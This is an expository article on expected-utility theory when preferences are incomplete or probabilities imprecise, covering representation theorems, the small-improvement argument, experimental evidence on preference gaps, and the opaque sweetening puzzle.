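# Expected-Utility Maximisation with Incomplete Preferences and Ill-Defined Probabilities

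## What expected-utility theory assumes

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It concerns an agent, usually a person but possibly anything that deliberates and acts, who faces several options, each of which may lead to several outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability that the option leads to that outcome. The rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. For example, an even chance of outcomes with utilities of 10 and 2 has an expected utility of 6, so the agent should prefer it to a certain outcome with a utility of 5.

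Economists use this rule to assess policies, including policies on catastrophic risks, and a school of statistical inference is based on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to establish that an agent has the utilities and probabilities it requires. Utilities of the right kind exist only if the agent can compare every pair of options, and the calculation needs a single probability for every event that affects the result.

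### Preferences, ties and gaps

Decision theorists start from a single relation, "at least as good as", which they take to express the agent's own judgement. An agent prefers A to B if they hold A to be at least as good as B, but not B to be at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they hold each to be at least as good as the other, and have a preferential gap if they hold neither to be. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone who finds an apple and an orange so different that they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good.

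A single choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap, since the agent might take either fruit in both cases. A small improvement, such as adding a coin to the apple, can distinguish them. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer the apple with the coin, while someone with a gap may still have no preference. The apple with the coin is called a sweetening of the apple, and a slightly worse version, such as a bruised apple, is called a souring.

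A preorder is a ranking that is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). A preorder can contain ties and gaps. The further axiom of completeness says that, of any two options, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other. This rules out gaps but allows ties, and a preorder that satisfies it is called total. Expected-utility theory therefore requires a total preorder, but not a strict total order, in which no two options tie. An agent can be indifferent between ten brands of salt without violating the theory's axioms.

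Whether a rational agent's preferences must be complete depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists identify preference with choice, which makes completeness automatic, because the agent always ends up choosing something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and an agent may lack such a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It would be odd to call someone irrational for having no view on which is better.

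Identifying preference with choice guarantees completeness, but it leaves no way to describe a person who takes an apple only because they had to take something. It also overlooks behavioural evidence of gaps in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that choices reveal a gap when a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. A common middle position, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, permits gaps as long as the agent could fill them in without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

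### From a ranking to a scale

If an agent's ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, the options can always be numbered so that better ones get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so averaging them is meaningless. For example, an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the ranking but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's. Expected utility therefore needs numbers that also represent the size of the differences between options.

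The economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann derived numerical utilities in 1944 from preferences between lotteries, a method Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. If a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, we can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The traveller then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller takes Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is low and the lottery when it is high. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

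These numbers also determine how the traveller should choose between lotteries not yet offered. An even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok has an expected utility of 0.875. A lottery with a 90% chance of Cardiff and a 10% chance of Amsterdam has 0.9, so the traveller should prefer it. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok would be at 4 and the two lotteries at 4.5 and 4.6, in the same order. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. For the same reason, the numbers cannot be used to compare how much different people value an outcome. Two travellers may share every one of these preferences even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

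All this supposes that the traveller ranks lotteries by expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that supposition with conditions on preferences. In the form now usual there are four:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
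3. **Independence.** Mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent holds L to be at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Here

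EU(L) = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*o*ₙ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that L yields outcome *o*ᵢ. Any other function that does the job has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. The agent need never have calculated anything. Preferences come first, and the theorem is a statement about which preferences look as if they came from such a calculation.

The rationale for independence is that if a coin toss will give you N on tails whichever option you pick, N should not affect your choice between L and M, which matters only on heads. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the condition. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) recount the confusion that followed, which the economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared up in 1952. They trace the axiom's first publication to Jacob Marschak and John Nash in 1950. Many people's choices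 violate it in lotteries that Maurice Allais devised a few years later, though the dispute over these violations is separate from the one over completeness.

Continuity implies that some small enough chance of death is worth accepting for $10. This can make the axiom look too strong, and many people deny the implication, but they accept such a chance when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

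The first step of the holiday example requires completeness. Suppose a second traveller chooses Bangkok whenever the chance of Cardiff is below 60%, chooses the lottery whenever it is above 80%, and has a gap everywhere in between. This traveller has no single point of indifference, so the method gives no single utility for Bangkok. Any value from 0.6 to 0.8 fits the definite preferences, but using only one would fill the gap with preferences the traveller does not have. A multi-utility representation avoids this by using a set of utility functions, one for each value of Bangkok from 0.6 to 0.8. One option counts as at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

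Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid is an appropriate idealisation of reality (1953 edition, quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, 2021). They also considered replacing the single utility number with a list of several, but did not develop the idea. Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962.

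### Where the probabilities come from

The lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem have stated probabilities, but the options in most decisions do not. For example, a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but still has to judge whether they apply to this mountain on this day.

The mathematical frame for such judgements is a probability space, which has three parts. The first is a set of states, each a way the world might be. The second is a collection of events, which are sets of states. For example, "rain" is the set of all states in which it rains. If E and F are events, so are "not E" and "E or F". The third is a measure, a function that assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. It assigns 1 to the set of all states, and when E and F cannot both happen, it assigns "E or F" the sum of their numbers. Every set of states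 can be an event if there are finitely many states, but if there are infinitely many, the collection may have to leave out some sets, which then have no probability.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover both the probability measure and the utilities from preferences. The options in Savage's theory are acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state. The stroll below is the encyclopedia's example, with utilities added for illustration.

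| Act | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | very comfortable (1) | miserable and wet (0) |
| Stroll with umbrella | comfortable (0.8) | comfortable (0.8) |

If the probability of rain is *r*, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 1 − *r* and taking it has an expected utility of 0.8, so the agent should take it when *r* exceeds 0.2. We can also infer an agent's probabilities from its preferences. An agent with these utilities who is indifferent between the two acts must think that the probability of rain is exactly 0.2.

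That inference requires knowing the utilities in advance, and Savage wanted to assume neither utilities nor probabilities. He therefore started with bets on a fixed prize. If an agent would rather stake the prize on E than on F, then the agent considers E more likely. The value of the prize does not matter, since it is the same in both bets. Comparisons with repeated coin tosses then give numerical probabilities. If the agent regards the sixteen possible sequences of four tosses as equally likely, would rather bet on rain than on any three of them, and would rather bet on four of them than on rain, then the agent's probability of rain lies between 3/16 and 4/16. More tosses narrow the interval, in the limit to a single number. Once every event has a probability, acts can be treated as lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities.

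Savage needed six axioms for this. The first is that preferences over acts are complete and transitive. The second, the sure-thing principle, serves as the independence axiom: when two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. Savage's *The sure-thing principle* (republished online in 2012) introduces the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans were going to win the next election, and also if they were going to lose, and so should buy it without waiting for the result. The other four axioms keep the ranking of outcomes the same in every state, prevent the size of the prize from affecting which event the agent bets on, rule out an agent who is indifferent to everything, and guarantee that the states divide as finely as the coin tosses require. An agent who satisfies all six has exactly one probability function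 and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

Completeness requires the agent to rank all acts. These include every assignment of outcomes to states, even an absurd one that results in a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. Because Savage defines beliefs through preferences, completeness also implies that, of any two events, the agent considers one at least as likely as the other. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent who cannot compare the chance of rain with the chance of three heads in a row.

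### How the assumptions fail

Sometimes the agent's tastes are incomplete. The second traveller knows every probability involved and still cannot rank Bangkok against a 70% chance of Cardiff.

Sometimes an agent has precise tastes but imprecise beliefs. Suppose the walker's evidence supports only the conclusion that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3. Many philosophers and statisticians represent this by a credal set, a set of probability functions, here one for each value in the range. Leaving the umbrella at home then has a range of expected utilities, from 0.7 to 0.9, while taking it has 0.8. Leaving it has the higher expected utility under some functions in the set and the lower under others, so the walker has a preference gap between the two acts even though every outcome has an exact utility. The best-known case is Ellsberg's urn, which contains coloured marbles in partly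 unknown proportions. McCarthy and colleagues note that incomplete preferences can come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes, or both.

In other cases, a number needed for the calculation is missing. An event may lie outside the collection on which the measure is defined. A gamble may have unbounded prizes whose probability-weighted sum does not converge to a finite value. Or the agent may be unable to list the states and outcomes that matter, which decision theorists call unawareness. Replacing one function with a set of functions does not by itself solve this problem, because each function in the set may lack the same number.

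How much it matters that an assumption fails depends on what the theory is used for. One use is to represent an agent's preferences with a utility function and a probability function that together reproduce the agent's ranking. If the ranking has gaps, no single pair of functions can do this. Another use is to guide choice, and an agent whose preferences have gaps still has to choose. Expected value is also used to evaluate consequences, as when a charity multiplies the number of lives a project might save by its chance of success. The number of lives measures how good the result would be, and it need not come from anyone's preferences between lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply this measure or depend on it.

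The theory can therefore apply in one of these senses and fail in another. A charity may have an exact expected number of lives saved for every health project and of readers for every literacy project, but no complete ranking of health projects against literacy projects. A traveller's preferences may be complete and orderly, and so satisfy the theorem's conditions, even if they are based only on whim, but the resulting utilities are useless as a measure of what would be good for the traveller.

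The simplest choice rule for a set of functions is maximality, which permits an option unless a single other available option is better under every utility and probability function in the set. If the walker can also stay at home, with a utility of 0.75 whatever the weather, maximality rules that out because taking the umbrella scores 0.8 under every function. It permits strolling with or without the umbrella, because neither is better than the other under every function. A slightly stricter version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also excludes an option when some alternative is at least as good under every function and better under at least one.

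If the set contains only one pair of functions, maximality is the same as maximising expected utility. A larger set tends to leave more permissible options, and the rule gives the walker no reason to pick one of them over another.

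## Two careers and a small pay rise: preferences with gaps

Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and prefers neither career to the other. The law firm then offers slightly more money. The person prefers the improved law job to the original one, but still does not prefer it to the clarinet career. If the person had valued the two original careers equally, any improvement to the law job would have made them prefer it to the clarinet career. The person therefore has a preferential gap between the original careers, which means that they neither prefer one to the other nor value them equally.

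Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It uses the sweetening test, which the previous section applied to an apple and an orange, to object to the completeness axiom. Savage made a similar remark in 1954, and the two-careers example comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Two utility functions are enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose the person can judge the careers mainly by income or mainly by music, and won't give up either standard.

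| Option | Income function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 0 |
| Law with the pay rise | 11 | 1 |
| Clarinet | 0 | 10 |

For this person, one option is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high in both columns. Law with the pay rise beats plain law in both. Against the clarinet, it wins by 11 to 0 in one column and loses by 1 to 10 in the other, so the gap remains. A rise worth more than 10 in the music column would close it, so this person would give up music for enough money. Someone who would never do so shows what James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* treats trumping under the same broad heading as gaps. Trumping conflicts with the continuity axiom, but it need not leave gaps.

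Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because multiplying every number in the music column by 100 would not change the person's preferences.

### What the argument assumes

The claim that any improvement would have put law ahead relies on part of the transitivity axiom: if A is better than B, and B is exactly as good as C, then A is better than C. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) worked out how much transitivity the argument needs and found that a pay rise is only one way to make the argument.

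A pay cut can also expose a gap in preferences. If the person does not prefer the clarinet to a slightly less successful legal career, the original careers cannot have been equally good, provided that when two options are equally good, anything worse than one is also worse than the other. Even a change that makes an option no better or worse can expose a gap. One example is a music lover who has no preference between a Bob Dylan concert and a recording of *Tristan und Isolde*, and is indifferent between that concert and Dylan's next one, but prefers the next one to the recording. This version assumes that indifference is transitive.

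The conclusion does not follow without the relevant part of transitivity. The person might be indifferent between law and the clarinet, and also between better-paid law and the clarinet, while preferring better-paid law to law. That ranking is complete and contains no cycle of strict preferences, so at least one of the options on offer is always at least as good as the rest. The facts of the story do not rule out this ranking, and van Hees and colleagues conclude that the story alone does not establish incompleteness.

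This does not help expected-utility theory much, since it requires transitivity as well as completeness. If the person violates either, no single utility function will reproduce the ranking.

There is also reason to think the gap is the less troubling violation. Van Hees and colleagues consider a weaker condition than transitivity, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It forbids any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next but the last is strictly better than the first. The complete ranking just described breaks this condition, because law is at least as good as the clarinet, the clarinet is at least as good as better-paid law, and better-paid law is strictly better than law. A ranking that fits the story and satisfies the condition must have a gap somewhere among the three options, though possibly between the clarinet and better-paid law instead of between the original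 careers. Since a trader could use a forbidden chain to lead the person round in a circle at a loss, van Hees and colleagues suggest that the story may pose a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete. Their argument covers circles that include a strict preference, but not whether a trader could exploit the gaps themselves.

### Incomplete, on a par, vague or unknown

Raz held that neither career is at least as good as the other, and that no comparison between them holds. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, accepts that neither is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they can still be compared. On Chang's view the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Whether they can be compared matters to anyone who thinks a justified choice has to rest on a comparison. Parity still violates the completeness axiom, which requires one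 of the three standard relations to hold.

John Broome attributes such gaps to vagueness. If the lawyer's salary rises a pound at a time from almost nothing to a fortune, the clarinet is better at the bottom and law is better at the top, but nobody can name the salary at which the verdict changes. Perhaps "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. On one standard theory of vagueness, every acceptable way of making the phrase precise gives a complete ranking. So it is true that one career is at least as good as the other, even though there is no fact about which one. The two columns of the table would be two ways of making "better" precise.

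Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose the careers are incomparable across a band of salaries, and the band has blurred edges. Near the upper edge, it is false that the clarinet is better, but it is borderline whether law is better, so that claim is not false. Broome held that when one of two rival comparisons is false and the other is not, the other must be true. Law would then be better at all of these borderline salaries, which would make the edge sharp. Since the edge plainly isn't sharp, Broome concluded that there is no band of incomparability. The argument depends almost entirely on the principle about rival comparisons, which someone who already believes in incomparability has little reason to grant. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the argument, and describes a formal model in which vague comparisons coexist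 with several kinds of incomparability.

The pay rise cannot settle this dispute because, as Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument*, the test doesn't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is vague. But the difference matters for the standard argument for transitivity, which appeals to exploitation through trades. According to Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, and succeeds if they may be indeterminate but must be complete.

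The remaining possibility is that the person has a complete ranking and doesn't know what it is. Careers differ in so many ways that a mistaken or missing judgement would be no surprise. But suppose that the two columns share a common scale, and that the person gives probability *c* to the income function being their true ranking. Law then has an expected utility of 10*c*, the clarinet 10(1 − *c*), and law with the pay rise 10*c* + 1. The person is indifferent between the original careers only if *c* is exactly one half, and then they prefer law with the pay rise to the clarinet, by 6 to 5. No value of *c* gives the pattern in the story. Ignorance of this ordinary kind can explain why someone can't say which career is better, but it doesn't explain why they have no preference about which to choose. A defender could reply that the person has no exact value for *c*, but then there is a gap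 in the person's beliefs.

### From preferences to a set of functions

The career example started with two functions and derived the preferences from them. A representation theorem has to go from preferences to functions, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. The best-known one for incomplete preferences is in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001).

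Their theorem requires the set of possible prizes to be a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, and so does the set of all sums of money from £0 to £1 million, but a set of sums with no upper limit does not. The options are all the lotteries over these prizes. The agent's preferences must form a preorder, satisfy the independence axiom and be closed. Closedness means that if every lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the two sequences approach *p* and *q* respectively, then *p* is at least as good as *q*.

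This condition takes the place of the usual continuity axiom, which fails for the traveller who had a gap between Bangkok and a whole range of lotteries. Preferences meet the three conditions if and only if there is a set *U* of continuous utility functions such that

*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*,

where E*ₚ*[*u*] is the expected value of *u* under lottery *p*. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the result is ordinary expected utility.

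More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. We can multiply any function in the set by a positive factor, add a constant to it, include a weighted average of functions in the set, or include the limit of a sequence of them, and the preferences stay the same. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations generate the same closed collection from both. For the career chooser, adding the plain average of the income and music functions makes no difference, because whatever is at least as good in both columns is at least as good on average. The number of functions in the set therefore has no meaning. If 70% of them favour law, that doesn't make law probably the better career, because another set with different proportions would describe the same person.

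Later work has loosened the conditions. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) concentrates on lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. It also gives a representation for preferences that satisfy independence but are neither transitive nor continuous, which covers people who respond to the pay rise by giving up transitivity.

#### Aumann's one-way utility

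Forty years earlier, Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had aimed for something more modest. Aumann regarded all of the expected-utility axioms as implausible descriptions of real people, but found completeness alone "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted by McCarthy and colleagues). Aumann sought a single utility function that gives *p* a higher expected utility than *q* if the agent prefers *p*, and an equal one if the agent is indifferent. But a higher expected utility for *p* doesn't show that the agent prefers *p*, because the function also has to assign numbers to options that the agent cannot rank against each other.

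The average of the two columns is a one-way utility for the career chooser. It gives 5 to law, 5 to the clarinet and 6 to law with the pay rise. It therefore ranks the better-paid law job above the original one, as the person does, but it also ranks that job above the clarinet, which the person does not. Weighting music three times as heavily as income gives 2.5, 7.5 and 3.5, and respects the person's preferences just as well.

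One such function is enough for someone who only needs an acceptable choice. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that the option that maximises the function is always maximal, meaning that the agent prefers no other available option to it. But the function does not show where the gaps are or what else the agent might reasonably have chosen, so economists turned to sets of functions.

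Even a one-way utility doesn't always exist. Kannai (1963), in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, constructed a preference order that has none. Aumann (1964) then corrected his original paper, reporting that its Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, as they do for the career chooser, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

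#### How much continuity a set of functions needs

Dubra and colleagues asked whether a weaker condition could replace closedness. One candidate, mixture continuity, concerns only mixtures of two lotteries at a time. Suppose that every mixture of A and B that includes some chance of A, however small, is better than C. Mixture continuity then requires B to be at least as good as C. Preferences represented by a set of functions must satisfy this, since each function's expected value changes smoothly as the chance of A shrinks to zero.

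McCarthy and colleagues proved in 2021, to their surprise, that the converse fails. The result depends on the dimension of the space of lotteries. With three possible prizes, two probabilities fix a lottery, so the space has two dimensions, and each further prize adds one. If the dimension is finite or countably infinite, mixture continuity and independence guarantee that some set of utility functions represents the preferences. In every space of uncountable dimension, some preorder satisfies both conditions, but no set of utility functions represents it. The agent then cannot rank some pair of options, although every utility function that respects the agent's other preferences ranks them the same way. Any set of these functions would therefore add a preference the agent doesn't have.

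Mixture continuity can replace closedness in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues only when the set of prizes is finite. It cannot do so for lotteries over all the sums between £0 and £1 million, because these form a space of uncountable dimension. McCarthy and colleagues repair the result by adding a condition they call countable domination. Roughly, it requires a countable list of the agent's comparisons such that every difference in value is at most finitely many times larger than some difference on the list. The problem does not arise in the career example or in any other decision with finitely many outcomes.

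### A compromise that no weighting favours

A set of functions describes the person's preferences, but the person still has to choose a job. Suppose a third job, as an orchestra administrator, scores 4 in both columns. Without the pay rise, the options are law at (10, 0), the clarinet at (0, 10) and administration at (4, 4).

Maximality permits all three. Law is better than administration in the income column and worse in the music column, and the clarinet is the reverse, so neither is better than administration in both. E-admissibility is stricter, and permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set. This rules out administration, which does not have the highest score in either column or under any weighted average of the two. If income has weight *w* and music has weight 1 − *w*, law scores 10*w*, the clarinet scores 10(1 − *w*), and administration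 scores 4 whatever the weight, while at least one of the other two always scores 5 or more.

The case against administration is that some other job will turn out to be better however the person resolves the conflict between income and music. The case for it is that the person hasn't resolved the conflict and may never do so, and they don't prefer any particular job on the list to administration. The person has a better argument for rejecting administration if they can toss a coin between law and the clarinet. The toss has an expected utility of 5 in each column, which beats administration's 4 in both, so maximality then rules out administration too. Evren allows preferences with this pattern, in which an even mixture of two options beats a third that neither beats alone, but adopts a refined standard of choice that excludes the third.

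E-admissibility can depend on which set of utility functions we use to represent the preferences, whereas maximality depends only on the preferences themselves. Suppose that administration scored 6 in each column instead of 4. It would still not come top in either, so E-admissibility would exclude it if the set contained only the income and music functions. If we add their average to the set, administration comes top with 6 against 5 for each of the other two. Yet the larger set represents the same preferences. For E-admissibility to depend on the preferences alone, the set has to include all the weighted averages of its functions.

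With the averages included, the two rules often agree when the person can also choose any lottery over the available options. Evren proved that they always agree in this setting when every function in a suitably bounded set respects all of the agent's strict preferences. The sets in Dubra and colleagues' theorem need not have this property. For example, a law job at (10, 3) is better than one at (10, 0), but the income function alone gives them the same value, so someone who maximised it could end up with the worse job.

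### How often people report a gap

Most experiments on choice cannot detect gaps, because they require the subject to pick something. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people decline to pick. More than 1,300 people took part online across all versions, 639 of them in the main sample. They compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was, and another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. For each pair, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them.

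The payment scheme gave subjects a reason to use the last answer honestly. An algorithm estimated each subject's preferences from the pairs they had ranked, ignoring those they had declined to rank, and predicted which gamble they would prefer in a question they had not seen. The subject then received that gamble.

In the main sample, 39% of subjects reported a gap at least once, but gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Those subjects reported an average of 3.3 gaps in 50 comparisons. They seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The payoffs of the two gambles also tended to differ more in gaps than in ties, much as a career in law differs more from one playing the clarinet than from another law job.

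Most of the incompleteness seems to come from people's attitudes to risk and money rather than from uncertainty about the chance of a verb. Of the subjects who were certain of their probability, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were not. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported one. Aumann's theory also places the incompleteness in tastes and treats probabilities as known.

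Subjects also faced the same comparisons without the option to decline or report a tie. Under this forced choice, 4.0% of choices violated transitivity. When subjects could decline, the rate was 1.7% of strict preferences, or 3.3% if violations involving ties are included. Of the forced-choice violations, 29% involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere marked as a tie or a gap, compared with 22% of the consistent choices. Hidden gaps and ties are therefore at best a partial explanation.

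Subjects reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when they could decline to state one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that the subjects didn't know they had, and if so, 98% of the sample had incomplete preferences. Their suggestion fits the finding that reversals were most common in the comparisons where other subjects most often reported a gap. But the 98% figure is much less well supported than the 39%, because difficult comparisons would produce more careless answers as well as more gaps. When one gamble paid more whatever happened, subjects ranked it higher only 89% of the time, which suggests that much of the 14% is error.

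More complicated questions produced more gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti gave a further group of 200 people questions in which some payoffs were hidden or written as convoluted sums, and 76% reported at least one gap. About half declined to rank the gambles with the convoluted sums. Someone who won't work out what a gamble pays may still have a complete ranking of the payoffs, so ignorance explains this result at least as well as incomplete preferences do. The result does show that people use the option to decline when they have reason to.

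All of these were gambles for small amounts of money, which differ from each other far less than two careers do. Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely offer a "don't know" button. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, and explain how a population's total choices can sometimes show that not everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to Ohio's 2018 mid-term elections. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that when researchers cannot control which options a person chooses from, dropping completeness makes it computationally hard to test whether the person's choices are consistent with maximising a preference.

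## Two boxes with hidden prizes: gaps combined with chance

The person choosing between law and the clarinet knew what each option would bring. When an agent with gaps in their preferences also faces chance, one option can have higher expected utility than another under every utility function in the agent's set, even though the agent knows they won't prefer its result to the other's, whatever happens.

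*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes an agent with a preferential gap between two items, A and B. Adding a dollar to either item does not close the gap. A fair coin determines which item goes in which of two opaque boxes. The agent then sees a dollar go into the right-hand box and may take either box.

| Choice | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
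| Take the left box | B | A |

In each column the agent has a gap between the contents of the two boxes. Yet the right box has the higher expected utility under every function *u* that fits the agent's preferences. Its advantage is

½[*u*(A and a dollar) − *u*(A)] + ½[*u*(B and a dollar) − *u*(B)],

and both brackets are positive. Suppose that A scores 10 and 0 on two utility functions and B scores 0 and 10, as law and the clarinet did, and that the dollar adds 1 to every score. The left box then has an expected score of 5 on each function and the right box has 6. Philosophers call this puzzle opaque sweetening, and they disagree about whether the agent must take the right box.

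### Whether the agent must take the dollar

Hare gave arguments on both sides but leaned towards yes. One argument is that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and the agent knows of no reason to take the left one. Another compares the puzzle with a simpler game, in which a single box contains A or B and the agent can take it with or without a dollar. Here the agent should clearly take the dollar. But both games offer a choice between an even chance of A or B and the same chance with a dollar added. If only the possible outcomes and their chances matter, the agent must take the right box in the original puzzle too.

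Hare's theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. This is E-admissibility applied to a set containing a utility function for every such completion. Maximality also rules out the left box, since the right box has higher expected utility under every function in the set.

The argument for the other side is that whatever the agent saw on looking inside the boxes, they would have no preference between them. The agent knows this in advance, so it seems reasonable to defer to their better-informed self and take either box. Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend this answer in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, using a principle they call Competitiveness. It permits an option if there is no state in which the agent prefers another option's outcome.

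Bales and colleagues reply to the argument from reasons with an example. Your house has burnt down, and a charity has tossed a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It has also added a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both. You care most about getting the casual voucher together with a suit, which can happen only if you take the left box. Yet each box offers the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box contains a dollar, so counting reasons item by item would recommend the wrong box. The example defeats that way of counting but not prospectism, which compares whole outcomes and so can also recommend the left box.

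They also object that prospectism depends too much on the coin being fair. Suppose A goes into the right box only if a die lands on six. In the one-box game you should take the dollar whatever the odds, but in the two-box game prospectism now permits either box. With the scores above, it requires the right box only when the chance that it contains A is between 45% and 55%. A defender can accept this result. Once the odds are uneven, the choice of box is partly a choice between a better chance of A and a better chance of B, and a dollar is too little to settle it.

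In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) quotes a further objection from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, that requiring the right box means requiring a choice the agent is certain will bring no improvement in value. Schoenfield attributes this requirement to an "expected-value fetish". But the case for the right box doesn't need expected values. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader argues that agents should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when they cannot compare all the outcomes. One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can pair off equal portions of their probability so that the first gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Here we pair the 50% chance of A plus a dollar with the 50% chance of A, and do the same for B. The right box has the better outcome in both pairs.

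Competitiveness conflicts with stochastic dominance, so anyone with gaps like these has to reject one of them. Lederman gives a separate reason to reject Competitiveness, using a collector called Mira. Mira values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each additional matchstick, and neither seeks nor avoids risk. She has a gap between what she owns now and a trade that gains two matchsticks for one marble, and another gap for the reverse trade. (The quantities here are half of Lederman's.)

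Suppose Mira chooses between two bets on the same coin toss. The matchstick bet loses two matchsticks on heads and wins two on tails, for an average of zero. The marble bet loses one marble on heads and wins two on tails, for an average gain of half a marble. Given how she values each good, she should prefer the marble bet. But on heads, the marble bet leaves her two matchsticks better off and one marble worse off than the matchstick bet. On tails, it leaves her two marbles better off and two matchsticks worse off. She prefers neither exchange, so Competitiveness permits the matchstick bet.

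Deferentialism, Hare's alternative to prospectism, satisfies Competitiveness but has an even stranger consequence. Because it lets an agent use a different utility function in each state, it permits Mira to refuse a coin toss that would win her a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails. She could give each matchstick a weight of 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails, so that the possible gain counts for 0.1 and the possible loss for 0.999.

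### A gamble with no preferred prize

Mira's harder case is a single coin toss. We can write each outcome as a change in matchsticks followed by a change in marbles, so what she has now is (0, 0). Heads gives her (2, −1) and tails gives her (−1, 2). She has a gap between each of these prizes and (0, 0), but on average the toss gains her half a matchstick and half a marble, and she would prefer that bundle to what she has. The toss comes out half a unit ahead whether we count only matchsticks, only marbles, or any weighted average of the two.

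The orchestra job in the previous section had the same structure. A coin toss between law and the clarinet was better than that job, although neither career was.

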